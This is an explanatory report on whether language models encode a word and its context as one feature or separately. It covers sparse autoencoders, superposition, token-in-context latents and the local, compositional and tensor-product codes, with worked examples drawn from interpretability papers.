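# Token-in-context features: does a language model represent a word and its context as one feature or as several?

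## Tokens, features and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a physics textbook, the word "the" appears thousands of times. Each time, the model's internal state has to represent at least two facts, that the current word is "the" and that the surrounding text is about physics. The model might represent these facts separately, reusing its representation of "the" in a cookery book and its representation of physics at the word "energy". Or it might have a single representation for "the" in physics text and a different one for "the" in recipes.

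*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) raised the question in roughly this form. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into simpler parts, to a very small language model. Many of the parts responded to one common word in one kind of writing, which the team had not expected. The question matters to anyone who wants an inventory of what a model represents, because a thousand words and a thousand kinds of text take two thousand items if stored separately and up to a million if stored as pairs.

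### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage "the" has the same vector in a physics text as in any other, so the vector contains no information about physics. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers.

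A layer normally has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so an earlier word such as "momentum" can add information about physics at the position of "the". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. A common non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a ReLU and a suitable threshold, a neuron can respond only to "the" in a physics text, staying at zero for "the" in a recipe and for "energy" in a physics text. An MLP layer can therefore compute the combination of word and context, though this doesn't show that it does.

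In this report, an activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one token position in one layer. It can come from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, and applied their autoencoder to the activations of those neurons.

The model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities for the next token, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so adding 1 to the logit of "electron" multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits depend linearly on the final vector. In a one-layer model, no other layers follow the MLP layer, so a researcher can use the weights to determine,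 to a good approximation, which next tokens a given pattern of neuron activations makes more likely.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model represents. Most work on the subject assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". This decomposition is expected rather than measured.

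A vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model clearly represents more than 512 properties. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra features in directions that were no longer at right angles.

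The drawback is interference, which means that if two directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of the other. But features seldom interfere when few are active at once, and a ReLU with a negative offset can remove much of the faint noise. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Because of superposition, a small model could have separate directions for hundreds of word-and-context pairs, so its size alone doesn't settle the question about "the". Superposition also makes individual neurons a poor guide to features. For example, one neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

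### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation, re-describes it using a small selection from a long list of learned directions, and rebuilds the activation from that description. Its learned units are latents, and each latent gets a value of zero or more for each activation. Write $x$ for the activation and $z$ for the list of $m$ latent values. The encoder computes

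$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and the decoder computes the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = b_d + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$: the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

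$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the latent values, which pushes most latents to zero. The autoencoder needs both terms because it could minimize the penalty alone by switching every latent off, and if only the error counted, it could use a little of every latent on every token. The decoder directions all have length 1 because otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

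Researchers use the L1 penalty as a proxy for the number of active latents, which they usually want to keep low. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set this number directly. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It is trained on the reconstruction error, plus a small extra term that keeps latents from falling out of use. Later designs let the number of active latents vary between tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average number, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

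The result therefore depends on two settings. Dictionary width, the number $m$ of latents, limits how many directions the autoencoder can represent. Sparsity, which $\lambda$ or $k$ controls, limits how many of them it can use at once. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses public autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents for each of 26 layers and roughly 100 active on a token.

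Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but it would explain nothing. More width and fewer active latents therefore don't always make an autoencoder more useful. At practical sizes, reconstruction is imperfect. When they replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

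### One activation, three latents

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and at "the" in a physics text it is $x = (4, 3)$. The autoencoder has three latents. Each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, $b_d$ is zero, and the encoder subtracts 0.5 from every latent.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Before the ReLU | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (1, 0) | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
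| physics | (0, 1) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −4.8 − 0.5 = −5.3 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 1) = (3.5, 2.5). It misses each number by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, and the loss is 6.5. The third latent illustrates superposition. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the code direction overlaps with the other two, and the ReLU discards the overlap.

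Without the subtraction of 0.5, the values would be 4 and 3 and the reconstruction would be exact, but the loss would rise to 7. The L1 penalty therefore favors understating every value. Gao and colleagues give this distortion as one reason for preferring TopK. A TopK version with no subtraction and $k = 2$ returns (4, 3) exactly. With $k = 1$, it keeps only "the" and returns (4, 0), losing the physics information.

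The autoencoder contains only numbers. The labels in the table come from researchers, who name a latent after looking at the texts on which it is active.

### Latents and features

Another dictionary could replace the first latent with one whose decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6). Its value for the same activation, again without the subtraction, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) is (4, 3), so this one latent rebuilds the activation perfectly. A researcher who found it active at "the" in physics texts, and nowhere else, would label it "the in physics". Only the dictionary has changed, not the activation or the model that produced it. The sparsity rule favors the dictionary with the combined latent, which is one reason to be suspicious of such latents.

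A latent is something the autoencoder has learned, while a feature is something researchers suppose the model has. The question about "the in physics" depends on this distinction. Researchers agree that autoencoders contain latents for particular words in particular contexts, but they disagree about whether the model contains matching features.

Usage of "feature" and "latent" varies across the literature. Bricken and colleagues call the autoencoder's units features, so their "token-in-context features" are, strictly, latents. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, likewise uses "feature" for a value that a single latent computes. The glossary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reserves "latent" for the learned unit. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relation between features and latents most plainly: activations are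 sums of unknown "ground truth" vectors, and the hope is that the dictionary contains a learned vector close to each one. The loss does not measure whether it does, because the true vectors are not available for comparison.

No amount of data could settle the question if two features always occurred together, because reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). But "the" and physics each often occur without the other. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that such cases favour separate entries. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by coining "sidewalktree", but they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk half when describing a tree standing alone.

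Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough sparse dictionary recovers the model's most common features, and that a larger one recovers more of them. If the theorem applied to the autoencoders in use, a latent for "the in physics" would be fairly good evidence that the model has such a feature. But the theorem assumes that the linear representation hypothesis is true and that the sparsity setting suits the number of features active at once. Nobody knows that number for a real language model.

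Latents can also reflect the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many latents for single tokens still appeared, including "span", "file" and the full stop, so a tidy latent does not prove that the model has a corresponding feature. However, most of the other latents from the shuffled model made no sense to the researchers, whereas latents from the real model had sensible effects on its predictions. For instance, setting a latent for Arabic script to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder's training never used those effects, so they are independent evidence that the model uses at least some of the directions the latents pick out.

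*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examines how the latents active at a noun change when adjectives are added before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active at "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with some new ones for the colour. On artificial data with known features, wide enough autoencoders behaved in nearly this way. In real language models, some of the noun's latents switched off as more adjectives were added. The model may encode a yellow shovel differently from a plain one, or the autoencoder may have replaced a general latent with a more specific one. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the list of active latents looks the same either way.

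## Where token-in-context latents have been found

A token-in-context latent is active only, or mainly, on one token in one kind of context. Bricken and colleagues found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and for the less-than sign in HTML. Researchers can check such a label by moving the same word into a different kind of text, and by putting a different word into the same kind of text. A token-in-context latent should switch off in both cases. A token latent stays active wherever its word appears, while a context latent stays active on almost any word in the right kind of text.

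| Latent | Same word, different text | Different word, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Token latent, such as one for the letter P | active | inactive |
| Context latent, such as one for DNA sequences | inactive | active |
| Token-in-context latent, such as one for "<" in HTML | inactive | inactive |

The DNA latent in Bricken and colleagues' model is a context latent. It responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and towards the end of such a string it is the only active latent, so the autoencoder's description of the activation includes the context but not the token. Another of their context latents responds to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits.

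Few latents are this tidy, which is why the definition includes the word "mainly". Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent also stays at zero on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", where a different latent for Arabic script is active. This looks like feature absorption, in which a specific latent is active instead of a general one in cases the general one should cover.

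Latents for words that span several tokens also switch off under both changes in the table. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a neuron that responds to "ing" when it completes the word "Trending", which their tokenizer splits in two. The context is a single preceding token, and the pair has a meaning that "ing" lacks, so we would expect the model to represent the pair as a unit. Bricken and colleagues found a longer example, a series of latents that respond in turn to successive words in a standard software licence, including those in "fitness for a particular purpose". A latent for "the" in physics is more puzzling because the context is a whole subject and the word means almost the same thing everywhere.

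### Labels based on what comes next

Bricken and colleagues' standard example of a token-in-context latent fits the definition badly. The latent, A/0/341 (latent 341 in dictionary 0 for model A), is labeled "the" in mathematics. It is most active on "the", but also activates on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", which are all followed by noun phrases. It raises the logits of nouns like "denominator" and adjectives like "latter", so "a mathematical noun phrase comes next" describes it better than any label based on the current word.

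On that description, A/0/341 represents an upcoming noun phrase rather than a word combined with a context. "The" is just the most common sign of a noun phrase. But the latent is still specific to mathematics, which leaves a similar question about whether the model represents "a noun phrase comes next" and "this is mathematics" separately or as one feature.

The mixture of words may also come from the dictionary's small size. Dictionary A/0 has only 512 latents, and the wider dictionaries separate "the" from "a", since slightly different nouns follow each.

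Bricken and colleagues point out that every latent in a one-layer model can also be described by its effect on the next-token prediction, because the MLP layer only affects that prediction. In a deeper model, an early latent can also affect later layers, so its effect on the prediction may be a poor guide to what it does. This effect is informative again for latents near the output. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a larger model that responds to the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. Someone who looked only at the neuron's inputs could mistake it for one that represents "st" in some kind of text.

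Apostrophes raise the same difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that is active only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Two others cover apostrophes in phrases like "I'll" and "We'll", and in words like "don't" and "wouldn't". Removing the first latent hurt the model's prediction of the letter "s" most. One could label each latent by the words before the apostrophe or by the letters after it, and either label would fit the examples.

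### Single neurons in 2022

Researchers saw words paired with contexts before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Elhage and colleagues examined neurons directly. To make the neurons easier to interpret, they first changed the non-linear function in the MLP layers to one called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. SoLU therefore leaves the list (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It barely changes a feature that has its own neuron but shrinks one spread evenly over many neurons, which encourages the model to give features their own neurons.

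The researchers trained models with between 1 and 64 layers. In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that a person could interpret after a minute or two rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the early layers of the larger models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word. They also found separate neurons for the less-than sign in Python code, IRC chat logs and HTML.

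Many early neurons fitted the pattern "token X in language Y". Elhage and colleagues suggested studying them as one family that varies by token and language, instead of one at a time. They also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes corresponded to several in a larger one. For example, a small model had a neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, and a larger model had neurons for individual words of this kind, including "die". Similarly, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers corresponded to neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in a hexadecimal number. They called this neuron splitting. It happens when the language model grows, whereas feature splitting happens when the autoencoder grows and the language model stays the same.

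These neurons are in one respect better evidence than latents. A neuron is part of the model, so if it responds only to the German "die", the model has computed that combination and no autoencoder could have created it. However, "die" means "the" in German and something else in English, so distinguishing the two helps a model predict text in both languages. The less-than sign is also used differently in Python and in HTML. These cases provide little evidence about whether a model distinguishes "the" in physics from "the" in mathematics, where the word means the same thing.

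SoLU also favours activity concentrated in a few neurons, which encouraged the model to form neurons that respond to specific things. Elhage and colleagues had to add a rescaling step after SoLU to recover the model's performance, and they suspected that this step let many other features survive as small values spread over many neurons. Separate features for "German" and for the spelling "die" could have gone unnoticed among those small values. Their evaluators judged neurons by the examples that activated them most strongly, and the group has since become more pessimistic about that method. They found the neurons for "die" through an informal, unsystematic search.

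### A hundred latents for "the"

In A/4, one of the wider dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, over a hundred latents respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Other common words, such as "a" and "of", and punctuation marks, such as the full stop, also have many latents. An earlier hint of this came from Smith, whose work they cite. Smith trained an autoencoder on one MLP layer of a six-layer model and found a latent for the dollar sign in equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

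Bricken and colleagues suggest that an MLP layer is a natural place to find token-in-context latents because it can respond to several pieces of information at once. This doesn't explain why the model would need a hundred combinations for one word.

The number of latents for a given context or word depends heavily on dictionary width. With 512 latents, the dictionary has one for base64, which is active on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 it has three, and with 16,384 it has many more. Bricken and colleagues worked out what the three do:

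- One responds mostly to letters.
- Another responds mostly to digits, and it gives a much lower score to another digit coming next. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit on its own rarely has another after it.
- A third responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers recognised it because it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

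The latent for digits is close to a token-in-context latent, since it covers a small class of tokens in one kind of text. Bricken and colleagues report that token-in-context latents often arise as a dictionary gets wider and its latents for a word or for a context split into latents for particular words in particular contexts.

The researchers traced how latents split in scientific writing. The dictionary with 512 latents had three for technical text. Wider dictionaries had separate latents for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory, each with more specific predictions than the broad latents. The researchers linked latents in different dictionaries if they were active on similar tokens, and chose the similarity cut-off to keep the diagram readable. Some narrower latents were linked to more than one broader latent, so the diagram showed latents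 merging as well as splitting, rather than a simple tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a fixed set of very specific features, which a narrow dictionary summarizes only coarsely. If so, the hundred latents for "the" are closer to the model's actual features than the single latent of a smaller dictionary. But an autoencoder might also divide up a word's uses merely because it has spare latents. A wider dictionary would have more latents for "the" under either explanation, so the splitting alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

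At least some of these latents reappear when researchers retrain both the model and the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point, then trained a new autoencoder on it. Both autoencoders learned a latent for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, in citations. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, so the latent is not an accident of one training run. But the two models learned from the same text and the autoencoders used the same method, so a systematic bias in that method would affect both runs.

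*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measured the effect of width differently, by giving a language model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time with no other text, and counting how many tokens strongly activated each latent. The wider the dictionary, the fewer tokens activated each latent. Splitting would produce this result, but the result does not show whether a latent responds to fewer words or needs context that a token on its own cannot supply. A latent for "the" in physics would probably stay inactive in this test, even though the test includes "the".

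Words inside parentheses or quotation marks would be useful to add to these examples. Punctuation shows where the context begins and ends, so a researcher would not have to judge whether a passage counts as physics, and a word usually means the same inside as outside. Bricken and colleagues discuss no latent for a particular word in parentheses or quotation marks, and no latent for parenthetical or quoted text in general. They discuss only a small part of their dictionaries, so this is weak evidence that such latents are absent.

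### Latents for a single token

Some latents in the narrowest dictionaries seemed to ignore context. Each responded to one token, apparently every time it appeared. Bricken and colleagues at first suspected a bug, because the latents came from the neurons of the MLP layer, which the model doesn't need for predictions based only on the current token. It can predict which tokens are likely to follow " P", for example, directly from that token's starting vector.

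They proposed that each of these latents combined several token-in-context latents. They argued that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, each with a different effect on the prediction, and that a small dictionary cannot separate them. Searching by hand, they found a collection of narrower latents for " P" in wider dictionaries. This explanation is reasonable for " P", but it can't cover every case, because the model with shuffled weights also had single-token latents.

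Single-token latents are less surprising in the residual stream, which carries the token's starting vector from the beginning. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million latents from six language models. For each latent they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and applied three criteria:

- One word, including its variants, had to fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
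- The second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest.
- The token had to begin with a word boundary, which excludes fragments from the middle of a word.

In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, 364 latents met all three criteria. The paper reports this as 1.48%, but that percentage comes from dividing the total for all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The share of all 294,912 latents is about 0.12%. The count also depends heavily on the criteria. Without the one about word boundaries, 4,227 latents qualify.

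Of the 364, 91% are in the first layer. Cho and colleagues explain this by noting that the first layer represents which token is present before attention has brought in information from other positions, so its latents can't depend on context. About 87% of the first layer's latents have no close match in the second layer, whereas only 16% of the second layer's latents have no close match in the third.

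The decoder directions support this account. Those of single-token latents are fairly close to the vectors the model first looks up for their tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same direction. For other latents the average is 0.39. Many single-token latents therefore seem to do little more than rebuild the looked-up vector. In a further experiment, removing such latents lowered the score for their token in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, so the model does use that information.

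We can't infer from these results how many token-in-context latents there are. The criteria are based only on a latent's strongest activations, not on whether it responds to its word in every context. A latent active on "the" only in physics texts could have "the" in all 20 of its strongest activations and count as a single-token latent. The search therefore groups latents that ignore context with latents that depend on it.

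Comparing models is even harder. The share of single-token latents in the first layer is 1.35% for GPT-2 Small, 0.50% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% for Gemma-2-9B, which suggests a decline with model size. But Cho and colleagues' overall figure for Gemma-2-2B is 0.47%, lower than its first-layer figure. That is impossible if both percentages use the width of one layer, as the paper defines them, so the overall figures for different models may not be comparable.

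The largest difference was between the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B and those for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. The Gemma autoencoders had 46 times the share of single-token latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents from five models, also reports this difference and attributes it to how the two sets of autoencoders were trained. Cho and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, because the language models, their tokenizers and their training text differ too. The search method also contributed to the difference, because it relied on activation values, which had changed when the Llama autoencoders were converted from TopK to JumpReLU. When Cho and colleagues searched by decoder direction instead, they found 2,872 single-token latents in the Llama autoencoders.

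### Tokens and contexts at different depths

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much latents at each depth of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct depend on particular tokens. The measure, token concentration, is the share of a latent's activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, it was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This agrees with the pattern Elhage and colleagues saw in neurons, where early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers represent more abstract things, and late layers prepare tokens for output. But token concentration cannot distinguish a latent for "the" everywhere from a latent for "the" in physics, because both would score high.

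Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that does test for dependence on context. For several models, layers and collections of reasoning text, they picked the 100 latents that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. These looked like context latents for reasoning. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. Many apparent context latents were therefore responding to words that are common in reasoning.

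The proportion of true token latents may still be lower than these figures suggest. Some of the insertions included the words that usually come before the token, and the researchers classified each latent by whichever insertion had the strongest effect. A latent that needs both a word and its immediate neighbours could therefore have been classified as one that needs only the word. Some of the latents that did not react to the insertions depended on opening phrases, such as "Let's break down". These latents were all chosen for their connection with reasoning, and the proportions could be quite different for the rest of the dictionary.

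### Words spread over several latents

A dictionary can also describe one word with several latents. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. Grindrod, a philosopher, wanted to know whether a language model builds the meaning of a word from simpler parts. In the opening of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator describes himself as "growing grim about the mouth". At "growing", only four latents are active enough to register:

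| What the latent responds to | Activation, as a share of its own maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45% |
| Words that tend to come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs connected with the body | 8% |

The first and third latents identify the word and its form. The other two reflect the context, a man talking about himself and his mouth. No latent stands for "growing" in first-person narrative. This is roughly what we would expect if the model represented word and context separately. However, the percentages don't measure how much each latent contributes to the activation, because the latents have different maximums.

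Grindrod says he cherry-picked the example because so few latents were active. He says that there are usually more, some of them hard to connect with the word's meaning. The example also comes from the dictionary with 4,096 latents, whereas the hundred latents for "the" come from a wider one. Forms of "grow" might split by context in the wider dictionary too, but they are much rarer than "the", so an autoencoder would gain less from giving each use its own latent.

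*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) has a similar example from the eighth layer of GPT-2. At "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges, the active latents include one for plural nouns, one for countable nouns and one for tokens that end in "s". The researchers named each latent from only its five strongest tokens, so the labels are rough. These latents also describe properties of the word itself, and would apply equally to "apples" in a recipe or a biology textbook. They are evidence that a dictionary can split a word into its properties, but not that it separates the word from its context.

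Descriptions of latents in a larger model give some idea of how common token-in-context latents are. Grindrod lists 25 latents chosen at random from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, with machine-written descriptions. Most describe a subject or a type of text, such as aviation regulations or legal citations. Only one clearly describes a single word in a single kind of text, the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Because that word rarely appears outside code, the latent could equally be a token latent, which represents the word regardless of context.

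## Three ways to encode a word together with its context

An autoencoder's dictionary could contain a latent for "the" in physics texts however the model stores the word and the subject. To compare the possibilities, we need to define them by the model's activations alone.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways a few neurons, each either on or off, could represent coloured shapes. Thorpe devised the examples in 1989 for a discussion of codes in neuroscience.

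In a local code, each combination of colour and shape has its own neuron, so one neuron responds to red circles and another to blue circles. In a compositional code, each colour and each shape has its own neuron, and a red circle activates the "red" and "circle" neurons. Ten colours and ten shapes take 100 neurons in the local code and 20 in the compositional one. Similarly, $m$ words and $n$ contexts need $m \times n$ directions in a local code and $m + n$ in a compositional code. We count directions here instead of neurons because rotating a code spreads it over many neurons without changing its geometry, and Olah treats the rotated version as the same code.

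The codes differ in what the next layer can select. A neuron there computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold. It can select any set of combinations from a local code, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. It can't select that set from a compositional code, because the two wanted shapes together use the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted shapes. Both pairs therefore have the same total, and the wanted shapes can't both be above the threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it.

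Selecting a single combination is easy in either code. In the compositional code, a neuron with a weight of 1 on "black", a weight of 1 on "circle" and a threshold of 1.5 responds only to black circles. A detector for "the in physics" could therefore work perfectly even if the model had no direction for that pair.

Researchers can also make the reverse mistake with a common tool, the linear probe, which is a weighted sum trained to detect a property. Olah points out that a linear probe would find "red" in the local code by adding up all the neurons for red shapes, although that code has no feature for red.

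A local code can also represent several objects at once without ambiguity about which properties belong together. If a compositional code has "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" switched on, the picture could contain a red circle and a blue square, or a blue circle and a red square. This ambiguity is less of a problem for words in context because each token position has only one current word, so the sum of "the", "physics" and "quotation" is unambiguous.

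A sum can also work when the context is the preceding word, even though both parts then come from the same vocabulary. Adding the two word vectors directly would give "of the" and "the of" the same vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a common remedy, which is to multiply the vectors by two different matrices before adding them. Each word then has one direction as the current word and another as the preceding word. That takes $2m$ directions, far fewer than the $m^2$ of a local code.

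Thorpe's densest code represents all the coloured shapes with four neurons, which can form 16 on-off patterns. Olah regards this as the local code in superposition, because the features are still combinations of colour and shape. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. It would therefore suit a local code for words in context, because two different words never occur at the same position.

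### The interaction term

Both codes are special cases of one formula. Let $x(t,c)$ be the average activation for word $t$ in context $c$, and write

$$x(t,c) = \mu + a(t) + b(c) + w(t,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, weighting each equally. The word's contribution $a(t)$ is its average across contexts minus $\mu$, and the context's contribution $b(c)$ is its average across words minus $\mu$. The interaction term $w(t,c)$ is whatever remains, and in a purely compositional code it is zero for every combination.

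Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, use this formula for words in grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. Statisticians call the method a two-way analysis of variance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) similarly splits activations into a part for the token's position and a part for the whole sequence.

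The smallest useful case has two words and two contexts:

| | Plain text | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| "of" | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| "the" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |

Changing "of" to "the" in plain text adds (1, 0, 0), and moving "of" from plain text into parentheses adds (0, 1, 0). If the model only added these two changes, "the" in parentheses would be at (1, 1, 0). It is at (1, 1, 0.5), so the interaction is (0, 0, 0.5). With no interaction, the four points would form a parallelogram (here a square), because moving from plain text to parentheses would change both words' activations in the same way. The interaction moves "the" in parentheses out of the plane that contains the other three points.

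An MLP layer could easily produce this. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ from the first two numbers gives 0.5 for "the" in parentheses and zero for the other three combinations. A layer that receives a pure sum can therefore pass on a sum plus an interaction.

The calculation above uses "of" in plain text as its baseline, whereas the formula uses averages. In the formula, $w$ is (0, 0, 0.125) for "the" in parentheses and for "of" in plain text, and (0, 0, −0.125) for the other two combinations. Both methods give the same answer about whether there is an interaction and which directions it occupies. The averages also show that a two-by-two table isn't enough to identify which combination is unusual, since lifting the corner for "of" in plain text by 0.5 instead would have produced the same $w$. Researchers need more words to settle this. If a hundred other words formed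 parallelograms with "of" and only "the" did not, it would be reasonable to call "the" in parentheses the exception.

The interaction's size can be measured as its share of all the variation between combinations, as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does for tasks and tokens. The share is zero for a pure sum and about 3% in the example above. For a pure local code, with perpendicular directions of equal length, the share grows with the number of words and contexts, from a third for two of each to 98% for a hundred of each. Houghton and colleagues' estimates for six language models reach between 5% and 24%, compared with about 50% for a pure local code with their two grammatical classes.

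A small interaction isn't good evidence that a model has learned anything special about a combination. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 word forms and four classes. In some languages, word and class affected the next token only through a sum of separate contributions. Networks with a ReLU often formed an interaction anyway, though its typical share was only about 0.6% in the widest networks. Networks without a non-linear function could not form one, because a linear function of a sum is still a sum.

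### Multiplying instead of adding

A third possibility is that the model multiplies its representations of word and context. The idea comes from Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, who wanted to show how a network could represent a variable together with its value. Give the word a vector $u$ and the context a vector $v$, and form the table of all products of a number from $u$ with a number from $v$:

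$$u \otimes v = u v^{\top}.$$

This is the tensor product of the two vectors. If $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 5)$, the table has rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), and a network can store the four numbers as one longer vector. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, each unit of such a network computes one of these products.

Now suppose that the word vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the same is true of the context vectors. The overlap between two products is the overlap of the words times the overlap of the contexts:

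$$(u_t \otimes v_c) \cdot (u_{t'} \otimes v_{c'}) = (u_t \cdot u_{t'})\,(v_c \cdot v_{c'}).$$

This equals 1 when both the word and the context match, and 0 otherwise. Every combination therefore has its own direction at right angles to all the others, so the code is local, though possibly rotated. Smolensky noted that local codes are special cases of the tensor product. Here, we cannot tell from the activations alone whether the model built its $m \times n$ directions from $m + n$ vectors or learned each one separately.

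The two accounts differ when the vectors overlap. If the vectors for "the" and "a" have an overlap of 0.8, multiplication gives "the in physics" and "a in physics" an overlap of 0.8 too, and the same holds in recipes and every other context. If the model learned each combination separately, we would not expect the overlap to be the same in every context.

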